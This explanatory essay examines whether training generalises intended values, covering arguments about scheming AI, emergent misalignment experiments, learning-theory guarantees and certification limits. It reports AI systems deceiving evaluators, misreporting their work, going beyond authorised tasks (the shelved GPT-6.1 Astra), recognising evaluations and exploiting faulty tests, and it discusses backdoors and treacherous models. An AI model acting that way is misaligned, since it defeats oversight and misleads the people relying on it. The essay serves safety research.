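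A system trained on photographs of smiles, frowns, cats and boats might later be shown a tiny smiley face built from molecules. Counting it as a smile fits the training labels just as well as not counting it. Yudkowsky argues that the system's inductive bias determines which it does, whereas the correct choice depends on what people want.

The toy filter's three unseen requests posed the same problem, but Yudkowsky adds that moral concepts are especially hard to learn from examples. A system cannot learn from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether to switch off the life support of a patient with severe brain damage, because nobody who sorted the pictures had to consider such a case. He also thinks that even a perfect concept of a human smile would be a dangerous goal. The system would seem to work while pleasing people was its only way to produce smiles, but it would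 stop pleasing them once it had a more efficient method.

The number of rival concepts gives us little reason to expect failure, because counting them ignores which concepts training tends to find. VC bounds ignore this too. By the same reasoning, no network should recognise smiles in new photographs, yet networks do this routinely. This criticism does not refute Yudkowsky, who says himself that the outcome depends on inductive bias. Even if a system has learned what people mean by "happy", it may not use that concept as its goal.

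### The counting argument for scheming

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a similar count in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. A scheming model behaves well in training so it can pursue other aims later. A model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because earning high reward now helps it pursue that goal later. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that do well, and, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

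In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answered the counting argument with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. In the parody, a network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do anything on unseen inputs. There are therefore "more" overfitting networks, so we should expect training to produce one.

Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers below 10,000 from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. If we pick uniformly among all the functions that fit the 992 problems, each of the N remaining answers is right with probability 1/19,999. By the union bound, the probability of getting at least half of them right is at most

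2ᴺ · 19,999^(−N/2),

which is below 10^(−184,000,000). Trained networks nevertheless generalise to new problems.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any. The results of this rule depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

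- If we join two random points on the circumference, the probability is 1/3.
- If we pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it, the probability is 1/2.
- If we pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint, the probability is 1/4.

All three methods use a uniform distribution, so the question has no answer until we know how the chord is drawn. Similarly, "a random goal" is undefined until we know how training produces goals.

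One reader replied that friendly goals make up a tiny share of the possibilities under nearly every way of dividing them up, unless we deliberately build in information that favours those goals. The post's author answered that very few of the possible genomes for a creature as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The point was that we can learn little about a selection process by counting possibilities if we have not examined the process itself.

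Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think that training avoids it. He concedes that this is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope reply that one could have made the same argument about overfitting and been wrong.

However, we know from tests on fresh examples that networks seldom overfit badly. An overfitted network fails such a test, but a competent schemer would pass it because passing serves its aims. The evidence that refutes the parody therefore doesn't bear on the original argument. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues likewise conclude that standard tests cannot assure safety. Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody shows that counting functions is a bad method, but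 an estimate that low needs positive evidence about what training favours.

### Counting programs instead of functions

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger and others objected that the parody counts the wrong things. Training sets a model's parameters, so we should count parameter settings, or programs. Suppose a model has M bits of memory and an algorithm needs L of them. The other M − L bits can be anything, so 2^(M−L) settings run this algorithm.

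Memorising the 992 sums takes about 14,200 bits (992 × log₂ 19,999). If a general method of addition takes 1,000 bits, about 2¹³²⁰⁰ times as many settings implement it as implement the memorised list. The corrected count therefore predicts that networks generalise, which agrees with the experiments on randomly drawn weights.

The same correction can be applied to goals. Suppose that specifying the intended goal takes G bits. A schemer needs S extra bits to work out that good behaviour serves its aims, but its goal can be whatever happens to fill the free memory. The ratio of schemers to well-intentioned models is then

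2^(G−S).

With G = 100 and S = 40, there are about 10¹⁸ schemers for each well-intentioned model. Swapping the two values reverses the ratio.

In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one commenter concluded that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. Another asked what counting adds once simplicity supplies the weights. I think the second commenter is right that the count no longer matters. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The remaining disagreement is about the sizes of G and S, and nobody has measured either one in a real model.

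### Would simplicity favour deception?

Hubinger argued in a 2022 talk that a preference for simplicity may well favour deceptive models. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A capable enough model understands what its developers reward, and can plan ahead.
2. If it has a long-term goal of its own, behaving well in training serves that goal, whatever the goal is.
3. Training then puts no pressure on the content of the goal, so a simple goal wins. The intended goal is complicated.
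4. Deception needs little extra machinery, because the model already plans and understands its training for other reasons.

The first step looks increasingly realistic. According to the research newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a pre-release audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found that the model sometimes recognised an evaluation without saying so.

The second step depends on the model having a stable long-term goal to protect. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces a separate "goal slot", since it is usually easier to train a whole network for its task than to keep its goals and skills apart. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate. This plan would be useless, but the planner would not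 be plotting against the hospital. The example shows that a system can contain an explicit objective without pursuing it cleverly. It is less reassuring about agents trained to pursue an objective through many steps and obstacles.

The third step depends on the language used to measure simplicity. A model trained on human text already has concepts of honesty and help, so a description that refers to them may be short, just as the hate-speech prompt was short when a language model was the prior. But a description that refers to "whatever the raters approve of" may be equally short, and a small G for the intended goal does not rule out the model learning a close substitute.

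One objection to the fourth step is that a deceptive model has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, which takes extra computation every time it acts. A bias towards fast programs penalises this extra computation, but a bias towards short programs doesn't. Belrose and Pope add that networks are biased towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour in response to subtle signs that nobody is watching. Their argument is weak evidence about large language models, which often have to change their whole answer because of a single word.

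So the argument describes a possible outcome of training but cannot establish how likely it is. The third step is the weakest because it assumes the intended goal is complicated without specifying what the model has already learned.

### Skill is easier to hit than good intentions

A newer argument for pessimism is that skill lowers almost any loss, while intended values lower it only when the labels reward them. For example, a model trained on a programming exercise with faulty tests still learns to program, even if it also learns to exploit the faults. This argument does not depend on counting possible goals or on the model scheming.

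For example, suppose raters compare a million pairs of chatbot answers, and in 1% of the pairs they prefer a flattering falsehood to an honest answer. A chatbot that aims to be honest will disagree with 10,000 of the labels. One that aims to please the raters may disagree with none. If their average losses differ by 0.01, the free-energy formula favours the pleasing chatbot unless its learning coefficient λ is higher by more than about 720. More labels from the same raters would increase this required difference. The generalisation bounds still hold, because they guarantee agreement with new labels from those raters, including the mistaken ones.

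Feedback from the world also corrects errors of skill after training has ended. A model that converts miles to kilometres incorrectly will get results that don't add up, and can track down the mistake. But it gets no such signal if it is slightly too inclined to seek approval. It may detect this trait, but it will judge it by the values it already has, so only people who know what they intended can supply the correction.

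This explains well why a flaw in the training signal can persist however well a model generalises. It is less convincing as a claim that nothing else helps a model learn the intended values. Developers can monitor a deployed model and retrain it, and most of what a language model learns about human values comes from text that people wrote for other purposes.

### The case that good intentions generalise further

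Beren Millidge used that second point in 2024 to argue the opposite. Text written by people is full of their judgements, so a model learns in detail what they value before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then only has to connect the model's behaviour to this knowledge. Millidge also argued that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Anyone can tell that a cure for cancer would be good, though hardly anyone could find one. A model's value judgements might therefore remain sensible in situations beyond its skills.

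Pessimists reply that a system can know what people value without caring about it, just as a con artist can understand honesty. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of both positions, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much an AI system acts on its own and how much people supervise it, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. These assumptions matter because a model whose work people check every few minutes keeps getting the feedback that its values depend on, while one that runs for months unsupervised has only what it learned in training.

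Carlsmith has set out the counting argument, but he finds some comfort in how models have behaved so far. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he considers the possibility that today's models behave acceptably because of a "complex tangle of strange alien drives". If so, he thinks it plausible that similar tangles could produce equally good behaviour in stronger models. Image classifiers, likewise, are still useful even though they make some mistakes that no human would make.

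### What a little bad training does

Experiments on fine-tuning give more direct evidence about which dispositions training selects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the code alone was not the cause.

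The failures were broad and strange. Introducing an interview with Owain Evans, whose team discovered the effect, Qureshi mentions models that suggested stealing cargo from ships and invited Hitler's cabinet to a dinner party.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues got the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters, using data such as bad medical advice. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and 99% were coherent. They then asked why the models didn't learn only to give bad medical advice. This narrow solution exists, but to reach it they had to add a penalty for changing the model's behaviour outside medicine. Without the penalty, training found the broad solution, which reached a lower loss for a weight change of the same size and was less sensitive to random disturbances. This fits the explanation of generalisation in terms of volume in weight space.

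OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that grows stronger when a model misbehaves in this way. Researchers could make the model more aligned by weakening the pattern and less aligned by strengthening it. Training on correct information also moved the model back towards good behaviour. OpenAI interprets the pattern as a misaligned persona that the bad examples strengthen.

These results count against the idea that a model's goal is drawn at random from a huge list. The models picked up a recognisably bad character of a kind often described in human text. The results also suggest that trainers don't have to specify every value separately, since values seem to be learned together. But the bias they reveal favours broad dispositions over narrow ones, and here it made a small amount of bad data much more harmful.

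### Good behaviour can spread too

If bad behaviour spreads from a narrow source, good behaviour might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They generated realistic conversations in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering, each designed to call for one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness or openness to correction. They used these conversations for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning and compared it with a model trained on the standard data alone, using the same amount of computation.

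The first model did better on 44 of 53 separately built evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on 3. In a stricter test, where the special conversations were all about health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On one of these, which measures whether a model avoids cheating on impossible programming tasks, the score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large gain that still left the model far from reliable.

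Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked several other explanations:

- *The conversations alone might help.* The same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness produced no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations. The reward for good traits improved seven of them.
- *The model might just refuse more.* Refusals on alignment evaluations did rise, from 13.2% to 23.9%. But when neither model refused, the trained one still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.
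- *The model might recognise tests.* On 16 evaluations built from real users' conversations, it did better on 14, though by only 3.6 points on average. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that they have not ruled this explanation out.

They then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice to see whether the good behaviour would last. The table gives the fall in each score:

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Model trained on good traits |
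|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models got worse at medicine, as intended, but the damage spread much less in the one trained on good traits. The comparison doesn't show that the traits made the difference, because the other model had received no reinforcement learning. Any long period of reinforcement learning might make a model harder to change.

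This is the best evidence so far for the optimists, but it doesn't show that a model is either good or bad as a whole. Across a range of OpenAI models, the average correlation between pairs of alignment evaluations was only 0.107. A single factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance. The evaluations therefore reflect some shared tendency, but a model can do well on most of them and badly on a few.

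Other work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that how a model is trained matters a lot. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that alignment training generalises when it teaches models, in varied contexts, why to behave in a certain way and not only what to do. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a related method, in which models first learn to understand the document that sets out their intended behaviour. But *Selective Generalization* found a consistent trade-off between gaining capabilities and keeping alignment, and simply mixing alignment data into the training was not enough to prevent the loss of alignment.

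These experiments all measure behaviour that evaluators can see. *AI Safety at the Frontier* also reports that training data describing how evaluations work made models score as safer on benchmarks. A model would improve on such tests whether it had learned good values or had learned to look good, so the results are much stronger evidence about ordinary misbehaviour than about scheming.

### A model that went beyond its instructions

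In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was meant to do more complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with users.

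Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", which means stopping before a task is done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions.

Pessimists can point out that skill rose while respect for the user's limits fell, as they predict. Optimists can answer that ordinary testing found the failures before release, and that a competent schemer would have passed the tests.

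The case does not show which explanation is right, because the public reports leave out what the training rewarded. If it rewarded finished tasks and seldom penalised unauthorised steps, the model learned what its trainers reinforced, and a better reward might fix the problem. If it consistently rewarded staying within scope and the model still overstepped in new situations, that would be much stronger evidence that intended goals generalise less well than skill. When OpenAI announced the decision, it still planned to investigate the cause. It has not published the failure rates or a comparison of versions trained with different rewards, which is the evidence needed to distinguish the two explanations.

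## Which other guarantees come closer to safety?

A bound on average error doesn't cover requests from a new distribution or show which requests the filter will get wrong. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* compares uniform convergence, which requires i.i.d. examples, with online learning and active learning, which can work without them.

### Learning from a stream of mistakes

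In online learning, requests arrive one at a time, and the filter labels each one before receiving the correct label. The requests need not come from any distribution, and an opponent who has studied the filter may choose every one.

Suppose the company has a list of 1,000 candidate functions, one of which is perfect. The halving algorithm keeps every candidate that has made no mistakes so far and follows their majority vote. Each wrong vote therefore removes at least half of the remaining candidates. The perfect function always survives, so the algorithm makes at most nine mistakes (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97), however long the stream is. A learner that followed one surviving candidate at a time could make 999. If no candidate is perfect, other algorithms guarantee a total loss not much above the best candidate's. Schurz's meta-induction has a guarantee of this kind.

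In 1988 Nick Littlestone worked out the best possible limit on mistakes for any class, including infinite ones. It uses a mistake tree, in which each node is a request and its two branches are the two possible labels. A class shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some function in the class gives the labels on that path. The Littlestone dimension d is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters.

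An opponent with such a tree can force d mistakes by declaring each of the filter's answers wrong and following the branch for the other label. Littlestone's optimal algorithm never makes more than d mistakes if the class contains a perfect function. For each request, it computes the dimension of the functions consistent with each label and predicts the label whose functions have the higher dimension. The two dimensions cannot both be d, because joining two trees of depth d under a new root would give a tree of depth d + 1. So every mistake lowers the dimension by at least one.

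The VC dimension depends on whether a class can produce every labelling of a fixed set of requests. In a mistake tree, the next request can depend on the earlier labels. This makes a large difference for thresholds on a harm score between 0 and 1, which have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension. The opponent first sends a request with a score of 0.5. If the filter blocks it, the opponent declares it harmless and sends 0.75 next. If the filter allows it, the opponent declares it harmful and sends 0.25. The range of possible thresholds keeps halving but never becomes empty, so the filter can be wrong every time. With i.i.d. requests, 369 examples were enough to learn the same class to within 1%, because random requests rarely keep landing in a shrinking gap. If there are only 1,000 possible thresholds, the Littlestone dimension is 9.

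A mistake bound limits how many mistakes a learner makes but not when it makes them, which is the bound's main weakness for safety. A filter that makes at most nine mistakes in a billion requests could make one of them on the only request for a weapon. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* points out that a learner can't be expected to get a pivotal decision right if it has seen nothing like it. The learner also has to find out that it was wrong, and for some harms it would find out too late to prevent them.

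Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue that it may be impossible to calculate such a bound for a language model. They treat each safe response to a forbidden request as a function that determines which tokens belong to the response. They then apply a 2017 theorem by Manurangsi and Rubinstein. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of certain logic problems, no algorithm can approximate the Littlestone dimension arbitrarily closely in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size), even when given the full table of functions and inputs. Spelda and Stritecky see an advantage in this, because attackers who can only send prompts face the same difficulty and so can't predictably break the model's safety training.

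The theorem is sound, but it supports these conclusions only weakly. The hard cases in its proof come from a special construction, and nobody has shown that the safe responses of a real model resemble them. If the class is finite, log₂ of its size is an easy upper limit on the dimension, though possibly a loose one. Attackers also don't need to know the dimension. In the experiments by Angell and colleagues, drawing many answers to the same request often produced a harmful one. Spelda and Stritecky tested their argument with a handful of prompts on a single question, which is too few to show much about deployed models.

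### Choosing which cases to label

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples get labelled. Suppose the company has 10,000 unlabelled requests sorted by harm score, and some threshold classifies all of them correctly. Reviewers label the middle request, which rules out about half of the possible labellings, then the middle one of those still in doubt, and so on. There are 10,001 possible labellings, so 14 answers are enough to determine the labels of all 10,000 requests. In general, about log₂ N questions can identify the right function among N if each question splits the remaining ones evenly. Unreliable answers increase the number only moderately. Once a single function remains, it is right on every distribution, and the company can finish this before the filter goes live.

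This guarantee is much closer to safety, but sometimes no question rules out more than one candidate. Suppose the class contains the right function f and, for every possible request x, a copy of f that gives the opposite answer on x alone. Asking about x then eliminates only that copy. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe each request, there are 1,048,576 possible requests and as many copies, and reviewers would have to label every request to eliminate them all. The class of all computer programs, which Solomonoff's prior uses, contains copies like this for every function. A backdoor that opens for one secret input is the same kind of single-request difference.

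*Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* suggests preferring f because it has a shorter description, but leaves open whether this works. Specifying one of the 1,048,576 requests takes 20 bits. Ignoring the few bits needed to mark an exception, each copy of f with an exception at one request therefore gets about 2⁻²⁰ of f's weight. This makes an exception at any particular request very unlikely, but the 2²⁰ copies together have about as much weight as f, so the prior gives little assurance that there is no exception anywhere.

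Active learning also fails if the class doesn't contain the right function. For moral concepts, it is unclear what the inputs should be. People can judge situations described in words, but an AI system would first have to translate its own model of the world into such a description.

### Asking when the candidates disagree

A filter can also keep all the surviving candidates and answer only when they agree. If the perfect function is among them, a unanimous answer must be right, so the filter never makes a mistake. When the candidates disagree, the case goes to a reviewer, whose answer eliminates at least one of them. With 1,000 candidates, the filter may need a reviewer up to 999 times, while the halving algorithm answers before any review but may make up to nine mistakes.

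*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, an online post about a paper on imitation learning, describes a version for partly random behaviour. An imitator has to act as a human demonstrator would. It keeps the most plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model expects the demonstrator to answer a request with probability 70% and refuse with probability 30%, while another expects 20% and 80%. The imitator then answers with probability 20%, refuses with probability 30%, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining 50%.

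The paper proves that if an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability under the imitator also has an upper bound. The imitator asks the demonstrator fewer questions over time. The proof assumes that the prior gives the true model of the demonstrator some positive probability. It addresses the threat of a treacherous model, which predicts correctly to gain trust and then makes one false prediction when that serves its aims.

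Commenters on the post raised doubts about the number of questions. One described a case in which the bad models take turns to err, so the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the true model's prior probability, and that probability may be extremely small. Another proposed a method for yes-or-no decisions that assumes the treacherous models have a total prior weight of at most ε and the true model has at least δ. The learner answers if the models agree or if the weight behind one answer exceeds the weight behind the other by more than ε, and otherwise asks. Early on, each question removes about half of the surviving weight, so there are about log₂(1/ε) of these. Later, each question removes at least one model with a weight of δ or more, which adds roughly ε/δ questions. With ε = 1/1,000 and δ = 1/1,000,000, that is about 10 early questions and 1,000 later ones.

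The cost therefore depends on how much weight treacherous models have compared with the true one. One commenter thought this ratio could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. A co-author of the paper expected it to be far smaller, because a treacherous model has to compute the truth and also when to depart from it. The commenter replied that a program isn't always longer than the parts it runs, since a short program can generate a long one. Nobody has measured the ratio for a real learner.

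A more serious objection for neural networks is that training may not find a good hypothesis even if the class contains one. The imitator compares many models, but gradient descent follows one path and ends with one network. A commenter wrote that the existence of a correct model is "cold comfort" if a deceptive one is easier to find. Developers could train several networks from different starting points and compare them, but networks trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes. The paper's author accepted the objection and claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

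### Conformal prediction and risk control

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, works with any trained model, even if its class contains no perfect function. It returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. Suppose the company wants this probability to be at least 90%:

1. It takes 19 labelled requests that it did not use for training. It gives each a score of 1 minus the probability that the filter assigned to the correct label, so a high score means the filter did badly.
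2. It sorts the scores and takes the 18th smallest, because 18 is 90% of 19 + 1. Suppose this is 0.62.
3. For a new request, it keeps every label with a score of at most 0.62. If the filter thinks a request is harmful with probability 90%, "harmful" scores 0.1 and "harmless" scores 0.9, so only "harmful" stays. If the probability is 55%, the scores are 0.45 and 0.55, so both labels stay and a reviewer decides.

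In the proof, the score of the new request's correct label joins the other 19 to make 20. If the new score is equally likely to take any place in the order, it is among the 18 smallest with probability 18/20, or 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. The proof requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 20 examples is equally likely. I.i.d. examples are exchangeable, and so are requests drawn at random without replacement from a fixed set. The guarantee can fail if users change what they ask after the company has computed its cut-off.

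The 90% is also an average over all requests, so it does not apply to single-label answers alone. If half of all requests get both labels, all the errors fall in the other half, where the error rate could be 20%.

The company can instead calibrate on harmful requests alone, which guarantees a miss rate among harmful requests. But to get a useful cut-off for a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, it needs at least 999 harmful examples. With fewer, the method has to include "harmful" in every set.

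Conformal risk control extends the idea to losses that never increase as the system becomes more cautious. Suppose the filter blocks everything above a cut-off on its harm score, and the loss is 1 whenever a harmful request gets through. With 999 calibration requests, the company picks the highest cut-off that lets through at most nine harmful ones. The next request could be a tenth, so its expected loss is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. If the worst possible loss were 1,000 and the company wanted an expected loss of at most 1, it would need at least 999 calibration requests, even if none of them caused any loss.

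These methods assume that the labels are correct. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI*, a contribution to the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, warns that proxy feedback, such as the output of a learned evaluator, can create dependencies that make a certificate invalid. A system may then appear certified while violating its safety constraints. For example, suppose a learned judge checks 10,000 chatbot answers but cannot recognise flattering falsehoods. The same flaw affects every label, so an error margin that treats the labels as independent evidence about harm is far too narrow.

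*Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* also derives conditions under which a valid certificate is possible again. In this example, people could check a random sample of the judge's verdicts. If the people are right, the true rate of harmful answers is at most the rate the judge reports plus the rate at which the judge and the people disagree. If they check 1,000 verdicts and find no disagreement, the disagreement rate is at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

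### A cautious estimate of harm for each action

A certificate issued before deployment has to cover every input. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes checking each action just before the system takes it. The method assumes a list of theories about how the world works, one of which is true. Each theory has a posterior probability given the data so far, and each predicts how likely the action is to cause harm. Because the true theory is unknown, the check uses the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory predicts.

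To decide which theories are plausible, they rank them by posterior probability. A theory stays on the list if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Suppose there are four theories and α = 0.05:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% | yes |
| B | 30% | 1% | yes |
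| C | 8% | 20% | yes |
| D | 2% | 90% | no |

The weighted average of the predictions is 3.8%, so a rule that used the average and blocked actions above 5% would allow this one. The cautious rule uses theory C's 20% and blocks the action. With α = 0.01, it would also keep theory D and estimate the risk at 90%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the worst prediction on the list is never below the true chance of harm, at any time and for any action. The data need not be i.i.d. The proof tracks W, which is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability:

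1. When a new observation z arrives, W is multiplied by the probability that the weighted mixture of theories gave to z, divided by the probability that the true theory gave to it.
2. Since z comes from the true theory, the average of this ratio is the sum of the mixture's probabilities, which is at most 1. So W does not grow on average.
3. A non-negative quantity that does not grow on average has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior therefore never falls to δ times its prior or below.
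4. This keeps it above α, so the true theory stays on the list, and the worst prediction on the list is at least as high as its own.

This bound leads to excessive caution. If the true theory has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and δ is 5%, α must be below 1 in 20,000. A far-fetched theory with a posterior probability of 1 in 20,000 can then block an action on its own. For i.i.d. data, Bengio and colleagues prove another bound that uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, but it holds only after an unknown number of observations.

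They tested both rules in a simple game with ten possible actions and 1,024 theories about the rewards. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game, so the most rewarding actions were also dangerous. When α was close to 0, the rule blocked nearly everything, with few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it seldom blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions. The guarantee with δ = 5% would again require an α below about 1 in 20,000, which is low enough for the rule to block nearly everything.

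Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't ensure that a sequence of actions is safe. Even a rule that used the true theory led to many explosions when it allowed risks of up to 10% per action. Twenty-five actions in a row, each with a 10% risk, give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The choice of theories matters too. One theory might predict when harm occurs and another when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two. A system that had settled on the second theory would not classify tampering with the records as harmful. The cautious rule keeps both theories if α is small enough, so it can block a first attempt at tampering, provided that tampering is harmful under the true theory.

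Nobody can yet run this check on a large AI system. Developers would need a way to estimate the probability of harm, for example from a description in ordinary language, though they would not have to define harm formally. They would also need to compute probabilities over an enormous set of theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest that neural networks could estimate these probabilities, but such networks make errors, and the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit those errors.

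### Can any procedure certify alignment?

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, a preprint, argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems can have all three of these properties if alignment must hold over an unlimited range of inputs:

- It is sound, so it never certifies a misaligned system.
- It is complete, so it never rejects an aligned one.
- It is tractable, so it runs in polynomial time.

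Any two are possible. For instance, a procedure that approves everything is complete and fast.

One of the preprint's two arguments is about computation. Checking whether a ReLU network always obeys even a simple rule is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems that most researchers believe have no fast solution. For systems that can carry out any computation, no checking method works in every case, however long it runs. Agarwal notes that deployed language models are not strictly such systems, because their context and precision are finite.

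The other argument is that a fast procedure can test only finitely many inputs, and two systems may agree on all of them but differ elsewhere. In Agarwal's example, a system answers 1 for every input above a threshold θ between 0 and 1, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give the same answers except on inputs between those values. If no test input falls in that range, a tester can't tell which system is aligned.

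This second argument assumes that the verifier sees only the system's answers, although the preprint's definition gives it the whole system. A verifier that can read the system's parameters would look up θ. Even without them, it could tell the two systems apart by testing the input 0.05. The general version sets the boundary between aligned and misaligned only after the verifier has chosen its tests, but a real verifier would know the boundary in advance. Random tests would also work if a small chance of error is acceptable, since about 18,400 of them are enough to estimate the share of 1s to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

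Agarwal's own experiment shows how much a verifier can prove with access to the parameters. It used a small network whose output was supposed to stay above 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs. The verifier passed whole ranges of inputs through the network's layers to calculate a lower bound on the output. It certified a region covering 49% of the square, which contains infinitely many inputs, without testing them individually, but it could not certify regions of 64% or more. The network may still have followed the rule in those larger regions, because the calculated bound can be lower than the true minimum. But it was right on only 95% of a grid of test points, so it may have broken the rule somewhere in the square.

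The argument from computation applies even to verifiers with full access. If NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, as is usually believed, then no verifier can be sound, complete and fast. But this result concerns the worst case over all networks. A developer needs a correct verdict on only one network, and can choose a design that is easy to check. Completeness is also the least important of the three properties for safety. A sound and fast procedure that rejected most aligned systems would still be valuable if it approved one that people could use. The worst case matters more if someone deliberately makes a network hard to inspect, as in the backdoor constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues.

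Agarwal also assumes a mathematical definition of alignment. Nobody has one for a general-purpose chatbot, and without it even a perfect verifier would have no property to check. The preprint's advice is sensible for narrower properties: a safety claim should specify which inputs it covers, what chance of error it allows, and what lies outside it.
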